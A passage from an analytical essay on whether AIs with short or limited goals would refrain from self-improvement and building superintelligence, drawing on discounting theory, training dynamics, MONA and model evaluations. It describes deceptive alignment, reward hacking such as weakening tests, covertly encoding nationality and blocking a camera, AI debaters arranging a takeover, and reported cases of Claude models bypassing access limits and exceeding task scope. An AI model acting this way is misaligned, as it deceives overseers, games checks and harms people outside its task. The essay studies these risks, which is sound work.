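This is an exception to instrumental convergence, at least in theory, but it depends on confining the AI to the room as much as on its short horizon. An AI in such a room could advise a government between episodes, but to run a government it would have to act on the outside world while it could still earn reward. Power and better hardware would then become useful to it again.

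### Would a short horizon last?

A short horizon gives no protection if an AI that can rewrite itself would lengthen its own horizon. In the online discussion of *Open Problems with Myopia*, one commenter expected long-term values to prevail as an AI reasoned for longer. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1950s, and their work suggests that whether an AI would make this change depends on the kind of horizon it has.

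Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best possible spending plan today will still want to follow it later. He might give weight to drinking champagne next 26 September according to how far away the date is, or because it is his birthday. Only the weight based on distance changes as the date approaches. Strotz showed that people who weight by distance from the present will generally abandon their plans unless they discount at a constant rate. With a constant rate, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

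An AI whose concern halves every week always gives a Tuesday twice the weight of the following Tuesday. Its future selves will weigh the two days the same way, so it has no reason to change how it discounts. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that the self-modifying agent it describes would not choose to alter its goal or its discounting. The ability to self-modify also doesn't necessarily increase how much an agent loses by being too impatient. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) derives an upper limit on this loss that is the same whether or not the agent can rewrite itself.

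A fixed deadline is stable too. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that an agent keeps to its plans in every situation only if the relative weights it gives to future dates stay the same as time passes. An agent with a deadline of 30 June meets this condition because, on both the 1st and the 20th, it gives equal weight to each remaining day of June.

An agent with a moving window fails this test. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent looks two steps ahead and can collect a reward now or wait for a slightly larger one. It plans to wait one step and then collect. But at the next step an even larger reward has entered its window, so it waits again, and it never collects anything. An agent that discounts at a constant rate eventually stops waiting, because the increases become too small to justify the delay.

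Self-improvement could trap an AI in the same way. Suppose an AI with a 30-day window can spend each day either working or making an upgrade that adds 5 per cent to its output. No plan beats upgrading for ten days and then working for twenty, which yields about 32.6 days' worth of output at its original speed. But the next day its window has moved forward, so it makes the same plan again and keeps putting off work. After a year it would be able to work about 54 million times as fast, but would have produced nothing. In practice the gains would shrink, and the AI would start work once a day's upgrade added less than about 3.4 per cent. By then it might be far above human level, even though it never cared about anything more than a month away.

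An AI that foresaw this would want to prevent it. Strotz argued that people in this position can either bind their future selves, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan that their future selves will actually follow. He thought people seldom bind themselves because they are unsure what they will want or what opportunities will arise. An AI that can edit its own goals could bind its future self more directly, by changing what that future self will want.

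Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, work out how an AI whose priorities shift over time would rewrite itself. Their AI gives a reward *t* days away a weight of 1/(1 + *t*), which is called hyperbolic discounting. On Monday it prefers a reward of 30 on Wednesday, worth 10 to it, to a reward of 16 on Tuesday, worth 8. By Tuesday it prefers the 16, because the 30 is worth only 15. If it could rewrite itself on Monday, it would change the weight to 1/(1 + *t* + *m*), where *m* is the number of days since the edit, so that its later selves would keep Monday's priorities.

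The same edit would turn a moving window into a fixed deadline. On 1 June, the AI cares only about 1 to 30 June, so it would make its later selves care only about those days too. It has no reason to add July, because on 1 June it doesn't value anything that happens in July. A moving window is therefore unstable, but this instability doesn't turn the AI into a long-term planner.

The edited AI would have nothing left to care about on 1 July. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), which also uses agents with a fixed lifetime, says such an agent is "presumably" retired when its lifetime ends. But if AIs controlled human affairs, there might be nobody to retire them. An AI still running after its deadline would not care what it did, including whether it built a superintelligence.

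The commenter's worry seems justified for hyperbolic discounting. Miller and Yampolskiy's AI would become more patient every day after the edit. After a hundred days, it would value tomorrow about 99 per cent as much as today, whereas an unedited AI would still value it half as much. People often discount in a roughly hyperbolic way, and Miller and Yampolskiy think an AI that took its preferences from people might do so too.

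They also give reasons why the AI might leave its preferences alone. Its designers may have blocked the change, or it may have other ways to control its future self. For example, it could leave that future self with less intelligence and fewer resources, forcing it to rely on the earlier plan. This would be the opposite of self-improvement, though they warn that it could also lead to bad decisions.

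A short-sighted AI might also act for the long term without changing its preferences. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an AI 1 point now but takes away 10 in the next episode. An AI that cares only about this episode should apparently press it. But if it thinks that all its selves reason alike, it may take its own refusal as evidence that its previous self also refused, which would leave it 9 points better off than if both had pressed it. An upgrade that lost the AI 1 point now and gained it 10 in the next episode would pose a similar choice. An AI that considered only what its actions cause would ignore this argument, since it can't change what its previous self did.

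### After the window closes

A short horizon also removes a reason for caution. Suppose the AI with the 30-day horizon can spend one day building a successor that will work twice as fast for the remaining 29 days and then cover the Earth with gardens. Building the successor gives the AI 58 units of output instead of 30, and it doesn't care what happens afterwards. An AI that wanted its fence to stay painted for ten years would have a strong reason not to build the same successor.

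Salib's argument relies on the risk of goal drift deterring AIs from improving themselves, and this risk deters an AI less as its horizon shrinks. Suppose an instant upgrade creates a successor that has a 1 per cent chance each day of switching permanently to another goal, after which it produces nothing its maker values.

| How far ahead the AI cares | Output must multiply by more than |
|---|---|
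| 7 days | 1.03 |
| 30 days | 1.15 |
| 1 year | 3.7 |
| 10 years | 37 |
| 100 years | 365 |

A short horizon makes an AI less willing to attempt slow upgrades but more willing to accept quick, dangerous ones. For example, an AI that cares only about the next month would be satisfied with a deceptive successor that behaved well for that month.

Such an AI would also skimp on safety checks. Spending five more days testing the successor that doubles its output would lose the AI 10 of the 58 units, so the tests are worthwhile only if they remove a risk of more than about 17 per cent that the successor fails it within the month. Unlike a patient AI, it has almost no reason to do alignment research first, because the research is slow and most of the benefit comes after the period it cares about.

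Cohen and colleagues recognise a related problem with their boxed AI. It might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They don't consider this very dangerous, because the operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room. But an AI in control of human affairs wouldn't need an operator to carry out its threats.

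In the online discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an earlier version of the work, a commenter asked about a proposed safety method in which two AIs debate in front of a human judge, and whether the debaters would be unambitious in the same sense. The reply was that they would not, because without a sealed room, either debater would have a reason to get someone to create another AI that would take over the world, replace the judge and declare that debater the winner. This new AI would still be in charge after the debate, even though the debater wanted only to win it. The 2021 paper suggests putting both debaters and the judge in one sealed room, and making both AIs lose if the door opens early.

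Many short-sighted AIs could also together form a far-sighted system. Yudkowsky made this objection in the discussion of *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, pointing out that a computer can plan far ahead although none of its transistors contains a model of the future. A research institute could give each AI one day's work on a ten-year project to build a superintelligence. Each would do its part to earn that day's score, as long as something kept assigning the tasks.

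A rule about actions might restrain a short-sighted AI better than concern about consequences. *Open Problems with Myopia* includes among its desirable traits that an AI never turn itself into a different kind of agent or build one. Even an AI that cares only about today can care about not building a successor today. The rule would also have to cover indirect help. An AI that merely avoided building a successor itself could still rent its computers to someone who was building one, and it wouldn't mind if they finished tomorrow.

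## Does training produce limited, short-term goals or open-ended ones?

We stipulated that the fence painter wants a painted fence, but developers can't give a real AI a goal by stipulating it. They choose which behaviour to reward, and the AI ends up with whatever goals the training produces. The argument that AIs would stop short of building superintelligence assumes that the AIs in control have modest goals, so it matters which kinds of goal training favours.

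### One score, many goals

A large language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then usually train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The algorithm uses only behaviour and scores, so it can't directly distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour.

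The key-collecting AI that Salib cites is one result of this, and Kokotajlo (2025) describes another in *AI Goals Forecast*. A small network was trained in virtual mazes where the cheese was always near the top right. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the network went past it to reach that corner, apparently because the corner was the easier goal to learn.

Goals that differ only in scope are just as hard to tell apart. An AI that earns a point for each fence it paints could want any of the following.

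| What the AI wants | What it does in training | What it might do in control of a country |
|---|---|---|
| Today's fence painted | Paints the fence | Stops when the paint is dry |
| A high score for today's task | Paints the fence | Awards itself a high score |
| As many painted fences as possible, for ever | Paints the fence | Builds fences, then perhaps a successor |
| To understand the universe, which requires staying in use | Paints the fence | Builds laboratories, then perhaps a successor |

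These AIs would behave identically until they met a situation where their goals conflicted. Developers can create some of these situations in training, but they can't put an AI in charge of a real country to see what it does.

### Why goals might have no end date

Carlsmith argues that goals don't have time limits by default. If developers train an AI to solve maths problems in five minutes each, "solve the problem I've been given" is a natural goal for it to learn, and that goal may persist after the five minutes are up. Making the AI indifferent to everything after that takes extra work. Developers may not know how to do this, and may not want to if they plan to use the AI for long projects.

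An AI that does learn a limit may learn one measured in actions rather than days. Carlsmith points out that training might teach an AI to finish each job within 100 clicks or keystrokes. A hundred clicks could take a minute, or months if the AI has to wait for a person to reply after each one. He thinks this mismatch between actions and time makes it more likely that an AI's goals will extend beyond the episode. A limit on clicks would also do less than a short time limit to prevent slow upgrades, because ordering a chip factory might take only a few clicks.

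Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect AIs to learn "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, on large scales, or in unfamiliar tasks and situations. For example, OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French, so it seems to have learned something general about obedience. Training may also favour simpler goals, and a network may be able to represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". The paper compares AIs to people, who grow up wanting the approval of those around them and sometimes later seek it from millions of strangers or from future generations.

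But a goal can be broad without being open-ended. An AI might follow instructions in every language and on every subject, yet stop pursuing each one once it was done. The French example shows that what an AI learns can spread to new kinds of task, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI's goals will extend further into the future or call for ever more of something.

Training may also be better at removing short-term unwanted goals than long-term ones. For example, developers might want green fences while the AI prefers blue. If the AI cares only about today's fence, it paints it blue, scores badly, and training changes its preference. If it cares about every fence it will ever paint, and understands that it is in training, it has a reason to paint green for now. Because it scores well, training doesn't change its preference, and it can switch to blue later. Researchers call this deceptive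 alignment, and Ngo and colleagues argue that it could protect an unwanted goal throughout training.

This could make a large difference even if most unwanted goals started out short-sighted. If nine in ten were short-sighted at first, and training removed 99 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the far-sighted ones, about 91 per cent of the remaining unwanted goals would be far-sighted. But the argument doesn't apply to goals that match what developers reward. An AI that only wants today's fence to be green already gets full reward, so training wouldn't push it towards a different goal.

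Carlsmith considers whether training might go further and make an AI's goals longer-term, because a far-sighted AI would try to score well to achieve its later goals. He doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Training makes tiny changes, each of which has to raise the score, and he finds it hard to imagine a tiny change to a man's brain that would make him care about the far future instead of an evening with his family. But people have made the same mistake about evolution by assuming that small steps could never produce an eye.

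Some writers argue more broadly that any capable mind will find something to want in a new setting. If you discovered that our world was a simulation on somebody's computer, you would presumably want to keep that computer running, even though neither evolution nor your upbringing prepared you for that situation. A mind is rarely exactly indifferent between two options, and even more rarely unable to think of anything better than doing nothing.

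This makes it plausible that AIs in control would want things beyond their assigned tasks, but it doesn't show how strongly. A weak desire might not justify a risky upgrade. But keeping a computer running is a never-ending job, so it could eventually justify one, as guarding the red car did.

Developers might also give AIs open-ended goals on purpose. Ngo and colleagues note that companies may train AIs directly on long tasks such as original scientific research or running large organisations. Customers would probably like an AI they could tell to improve the world, and an AI would probably struggle to do that well without ambitions of some kind. Ordinary commercial targets can be open-ended too. For example, getting people to spend as much time as possible on a website is a task with no natural stopping point, and a company might train an AI to do it.

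### Why training might keep goals small

Caring about the distant future is a disadvantage in training if it distracts the AI from its task. In Carlsmith's example, an AI with five minutes to solve a maths problem instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it in the next century. The letter may well make an eventual solution more likely, but the AI gets a low score, and training makes it less likely to write another.

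Developers can set up such conflicts deliberately. They could offer an AI that likes gold coins a chance to give up some coins now for more after the episode, then train it not to accept. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the AI understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, a far-sighted AI might turn the offer down to hide its real goal.

However, these penalties apply only when an AI acts on its concern for the future during training. If an AI can't affect the next century while it solves a maths problem, caring about it does little to lower the AI's score. Training could therefore leave a long-term goal in place because the goal rarely affected the score.

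A second reason to expect modest goals is that an AI no longer needs a means once it has achieved the end. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and add that survival helps the AI only until it has fetched the coffee.

However, training can turn a means into an end. If an AI does better on most tasks when it has more money or computing power, training may reinforce a liking for those things for their own sake. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might develop something like curiosity this way, because learning things is often useful. He also imagines an AI that has played thousands of computer games in training and likes to see numbers go up. If someone added a score counter to its office messaging program, it might neglect its work to find out how to raise the score. An AI that valued resources for their own sake would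 have an open-ended goal even if every task in its training had been limited.

Current models usually stop when they finish a task. A model that has written a summary doesn't normally keep checking it to become more certain that it is accurate. This is some evidence against Bostrom's prediction of endless recounting. But models may stop partly because they lose track of long tasks, in which case a more capable model with the same preferences might carry on. Their stopping is therefore more reassuring about AIs of roughly current ability than about much more capable ones.

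Redwood Research's behavioural selection model helps explain why it is hard to predict which kind of goal training will produce. In the model, training strengthens a motive to the extent that the motive causes behaviour that training reinforces. An AI can score highly because it wants a high score in the current episode, because it wants something later and a high score will help, or because a mix of smaller motives happens to produce the right behaviour. All of these can do equally well, so the scores alone don't determine which one training produces. The outcome would then depend on other influences, such as which motives are simplest for a network to learn and which it picked up earlier from human writing.

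### Three forecasters' guesses

Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland estimated how likely various goals were to be prominent in Agent-3, a hypothetical AI that could do all the work of human research engineers ten times faster. Their percentages add up to more than 100 because an AI can have several prominent goals.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the developers' written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
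| Doing what the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting high scores | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went with high scores, such as knowledge or resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

An AI that wants a high score on its present task is myopic, whereas one that wants knowledge or resources for their own sake probably has an open-ended goal. All three forecasters gave at least a 50 per cent chance to the category that includes knowledge and resources. Their estimates for score-seeking varied much more, from 5 to 50 per cent. These estimates are guesses, and all three forecasters stressed that they were extremely uncertain.

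It is also unclear how a score-seeker would behave once it was in control and nobody was scoring it. It might do whatever would have earned a high score in training, or it might take over the scoring program and give itself the maximum score. It might also want to protect the program and its score forever, which would turn its limited, short-term goal into an open-ended one.

All three forecasters thought it at least 80 per cent likely that Agent-3 would pursue different goals in different circumstances. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that normally maximises profit but would switch to disaster relief if people nearby were begging for help. He adds that an AI might behave consistently in situations like those it was trained on and unpredictably, though still competently, in very different ones. Control over human affairs would be very different from anything in training, so an AI that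 shows no ambition when answering emails might show some when running a government.

### Long tasks and long-term goals

AI systems can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, which might suggest that they also care about a more distant future. The best-known measurements are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research group in Berkeley, gives AIs a set of mostly software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, and calls this the AI's 50 per cent time horizon. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the AI's horizon, the fitted curve has roughly the form

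chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where a larger *k* means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* adds Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured in May 2026.

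| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Roughly 16 hours |

The later figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse at work that needed judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI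 systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

Equal steps on METR's scale may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AIs managing much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest.

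These figures don't measure how far into the future an AI's goals extend. They don't even measure how long an AI can work, since METR rates tasks by the time a person needs and AIs usually finish several times faster. Long-term goals and the ability to carry out long tasks can also exist without each other. A stonemason can spend ten years on a cathedral and care only about each week's wages, while a child who can't plan an afternoon may want her grandmother to live forever.

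Task length still matters because companies might train AIs by rewarding them for the final results of long projects. If a project takes a month, developers have to let the training episode run until they know the result, so training directly rewards the AI for looking ahead to the end of the project. An AI that cared only about the current episode would still be myopic in the technical sense, but it would have a month to make many worthwhile upgrades.

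Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. If that pace continued from 16 hours in May 2026, AIs would reach tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours) in around September 2028. Fithian's and Naam's findings give reason to doubt such a simple projection. AIs also may not need long training episodes to learn long tasks. Kokotajlo imagines that Agent-3 can work on its own for weeks, although only a tiny part of its training involved tasks that long. Such an AI would have learned to do long tasks mostly from short ones, and its training would have done little to determine whether it cared about anything beyond those tasks.

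### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers could instead try to train AIs for long projects without teaching them to pursue distant rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this from Google DeepMind, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. If *r1* is the reward for the present step, *r2* for the next and so on, training favours actions that lead to a high total of

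*r1* + *γr2* + *γ*²*r3* + …

where *γ* is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An AI can therefore learn to do something useless or harmful now because it makes a high reward easier to get later. MONA removes all the later terms and adds *a*, an overseer's judgement of how useful the present action looks for the future:

*r1* + *a*

The overseer judges each step without waiting to see what happens. An AI trained this way can still carry out a long plan, but only because each step looked sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this training removes the AI's incentive to control later states and rewards. The AI still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

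The method was tested in three settings where an AI could cheat by planning more than one step ahead. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model.

In the first test, the AI wrote checks for a piece of software and then wrote software that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write checks that were correct but so simple that bad software could pass them. The AI trained with MONA scored lower on its own checks, but its software did better on a separate set of high-quality checks.

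In the second test, the AI rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The AI with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh woman's finances neutrally, but when the researchers made her English and kept her income and expenses the same, it stressed how little money she had to spare. Its decisions were more accurate than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. The AI trained with MONA did about as well as it could without that information.

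The third test was a simple game in which an agent had to push a box into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the agent could earn a second reward by blocking the camera with one box before pushing both into the hole. It lost 0.01 points per step but gained a full point for a second box. When training gave credit for rewards far enough ahead, the agent learned to block the camera, but it didn't under MONA.

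The overseer's approval had to be independent of results. In a variation on the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model would then make. The AI again learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, because doing so now earned immediate approval.

MONA makes the training short-sighted, but not necessarily the AI's goals. An AI might keep long-term goals it picked up elsewhere, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it could cheat for reasons its training never rewarded. MONA also transfers decisions about the future from the AI to the overseer. An overseer who thinks building a superintelligence is a good idea will approve each step towards one. Human overseers could use their approval to hold an AI back, but if AIs were in control, the overseers might be AIs too.

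### Limits in writing

AI companies also write down which goals they want their models to have. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructed its models to pursue only the goals that followed from their instructions and from the document itself. It ruled out staying in operation or accumulating computing power and other resources as additional goals. For longer independent work, it called for an agreed scope that included acceptable costs and side effects, and a point at which the AI must stop or ask permission to continue.

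In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to gain or keep power in unauthorised ways and not to undermine human oversight. Anthropic also hopes Claude will care whether the arrival of very powerful AI goes well for the world, which is an open-ended concern. The constitution restricts how Claude may act on its values much more than it restricts the scope of those values.

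An AI that faithfully followed either document would have little reason to improve itself without permission. It is less clear how these rules would apply to AIs in control. If people had handed over power willingly, the AIs' power would be authorised. If nobody was left to give instructions or set a stopping point, an AI would have to decide what its assigned task was and when it had finished.

Training may also distort the rules. Kokotajlo imagines a rule that an AI must always act in humanity's best interests. While doing research for its company, the AI concludes that humanity would be better off if AI progressed more slowly. Raising this takes time from its tasks and lowers its score, so training gradually leads it to believe that its work is good for humanity after all. A rule against taking more resources than a task needs could erode in the same way. If extra computing power kept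 raising its score, the AI might come to believe it always needed more.

### What modesty costs

Limits on an AI's goals can make it less useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. In 2016 it played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because an overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance. It could still do better than people in other ways, and companies could improve the overseer's judgement with prediction markets or whole research projects, though these would be slow and expensive. The researchers don't recommend MONA for present systems, whose cheating does limited damage and is easier to monitor.

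Companies are most likely to accept these drawbacks where they can't trust the results of ordinary training. For example, it is hard to check automatically whether an AI has given a government good advice, so an overseer's approval may be the best available guide. It is much easier to check whether a program runs faster or a new model scores higher on a test. Ordinary reinforcement learning works well on these easily checked tasks, which make up a large part of AI research. Developers would therefore have the least commercial reason to use methods like MONA on the AIs best able to build a successor.

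## What do tests show about the goals of present AI systems?

Researchers can't work out an AI's goals from its training scores, so they study how the finished model behaves. Many of their tests give indirect evidence about whether a model would stop short of building superintelligence, but very few directly measure whether it would try to improve itself.

### Stopping at enough

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity near a target. At each of 100 steps, the model chose an amount to add, and the quantity then moved up or down slightly at random. Each unit added earned one point, but if the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of that distance. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each took the test ten times.

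Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage, but with two independent quantities, both sometimes pushed one far above its target. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini added 325 units to the second quantity at step 99, when that quantity was already more than 10,000 units above target and the first was only six units off. The model gained 325 points for that step and lost about 110,000.

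In another test, which had no targets, the models divided ten units at each step between two stocks, and each extra unit in a stock was worth less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first stock from the 11th step onwards and finished with 1,076 units in it and 154 in the other. This scored about a quarter less than an even split would have, before a penalty for imbalance. A hint in the instructions about the need for balance helped, but some runs still went wrong.

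These failures often came after a long stretch of sensible play, 41 steps in one case, so the models seem to have understood the task. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations without choosing between them. A model might start copying its own recent answers, so that a few increases lead to more. It might fall back on maximising when it is unsure. Or its training might have taught it to add separate rewards together, which can make pursuing one and ignoring the rest look best.

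A model that gives up 110,000 points to earn 325 is failing to pursue the goal it was given, rather than showing an insatiable desire for points. This is still a problem for the argument that AIs with modest goals would stop, because acquisition could keep growing without any AI wanting it to. For example, an AI that set each year's computing budget by repeating last year's increase could end up with far more computing power than its goal required. Designing a successor by mindless repetition would be much harder.

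The study doesn't show how common such failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked runs to illustrate each kind of failure and published no overall rates. Both models they tested are now old and weak. Newer models have shown a different fault. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that GPT-5 stuck with its current goal more than people did after a better one was available. This doesn't tell us whether GPT-5 would keep going after it had achieved a goal.

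### Now or later

*Utility Engineering* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure what models value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest very rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so each outcome could be given a score for how much the model valued it.

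To measure patience, they offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which concern for the future drops quickly at first and then levels off. This pattern fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Miller and Yampolskiy expected an AI with such preferences to rewrite itself to become steadily more patient, so its short-sightedness might not last.

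But Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, and there may be many such models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't respond to longer delays and larger rewards in the expected way. The two results may be compatible, because *Sparks of Rationality* used sums of only up to about $85 and included some very small models.

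*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) explains that researchers favour this kind of forced choice because it separates patience from effort and planning. It is less clear what the answers mean for a model, which has no money of its own. A model that takes the $1,000 now may be repeating what sensible people say about money. Taking the money now doesn't necessarily reflect short-term goals either, since a person might do so to invest it for her grandchildren. A test that covers five years also can't show whether a model cares about the next thousand years.

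### How much more is worth

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to compare different quantities of the same thing, such as different numbers of lives saved in a country. A logarithmic curve often fitted the answers very well, which means that every tenfold increase in quantity adds the same amount of value. A goal like this is open-ended because more is always better, but each additional unit adds less value than the one before.

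Suppose an AI values gardens this way and counts a single garden as worth zero. Each thousandfold increase then adds 3, so a thousand gardens are worth 3 and a million are worth 6. Suppose also that goal drift would leave it with just one garden. If the AI has a thousand gardens and a successor would make a million, it should accept up to a 50 per cent risk that the successor's goals drift. If it already has a trillion, it should accept a risk of only up to 20 per cent for another thousandfold increase. An AI in control would therefore become more cautious as it gained more gardens, though it would still be far less cautious than the fence painter. Nobody knows whether the curve would keep its shape at such quantities.

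Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models tended to dislike futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, were reversed. This fits Salib's assumption that an AI would fear goal drift, although the researchers stress that it doesn't show models resisting changes to their values. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without force, and most of the larger ones disliked gaining power by force. That dislike might discourage a takeover, but it wouldn't discourage AIs already in control from building better chips.

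These are all stated preferences. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they valued most a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores therefore predict what a model says in a new setting fairly well, but far from perfectly.

### Newer models take more risks

Thornley and MacAskill hoped that AIs would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on enormous wealth. Most developers' models are instead becoming less risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* offered OpenAI's models a choice between a coin flip for 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a smaller sum for certain. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the two when the certain sum was about 7.6 tokens. The figure rose to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6, which the benchmark counts as perfectly risk-neutral.

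An AI that was risk-neutral about resources would accept a drift risk of almost 90 per cent for a tenfold gain. The subject of the gamble, including any legal or moral objections to it, also had surprisingly little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's choices. Scruples of the kind Thorstad describes would not affect an AI that treated every decision this way.

However, the models' answers may reflect arithmetic rather than their goals. The benchmark paper attributes the models' growing consistency to the fact that newer ones more often calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. A student who chooses this way in an exam might still refuse to bet her house. The test also used only even odds, whereas building a successor might involve a small chance of total loss or of an astronomical gain. The paper warns that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model behaves when it can act.

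Anthropic's recent models are an exception. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the others and took more account of the subject, but its answers were also less stable. Its point of indifference shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the certain sums all together or one at a time, which made no difference to three rival models. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and very often refused to choose.

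Developers can train models to be more cautious, but this can change other traits too. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, researchers wrote a description of a cautious character and trained four open models to behave as if they always had it in front of them. The training also unintentionally made all four more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. That preference can make an AI more willing to build an unreliable successor, so this side effect could undo some of the benefit of caution. The largest model also became too cautious, turning down gambles it should have accepted under the researchers' formula.

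### Overreach on ordinary tasks

Some of the best evidence comes from mistakes AI models have made on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that reached data behind a fee or an access check, and one that ran commands on an organisation's server. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company attributed most of this behaviour to persistence, meaning that a model that couldn't finish a task as given worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

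A more serious case began with an equally limited task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve one piece of protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

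A limited goal is enough to explain this. A model will break a rule if it gives more weight to improving its chance of finishing the task than to keeping the rule. It has the most to gain from doing so when it is stuck and should give up, because it then has almost no chance of finishing within the rules. If the fence painter can't reach the top of the fence, it may take the neighbour's ladder, even though its only goal is to paint that fence.

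In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly said it didn't believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own, but had seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

The same reasoning could lead an AI to improve itself. If it can't do a job with its present abilities, its own limits are one more restriction to work around. In a very small example of this, several Claude models used outside web services to get around limits that Anthropic had placed on one of their tools. This gave them a little ability that nobody had offered them, and they apparently did it just to finish the task. An AI in control would run into fewer obstacles of this kind, since it could usually get what it needed by asking. But authority wouldn't help if it weren't intelligent enough for the task, such as curing a disease.

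It is hard to say how often models overreach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude gained access to outside systems without permission. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The rates of nine in 43 and four in 481 million are very different, partly because Claude probably had no opportunity to do anything similar in most of those transcripts.

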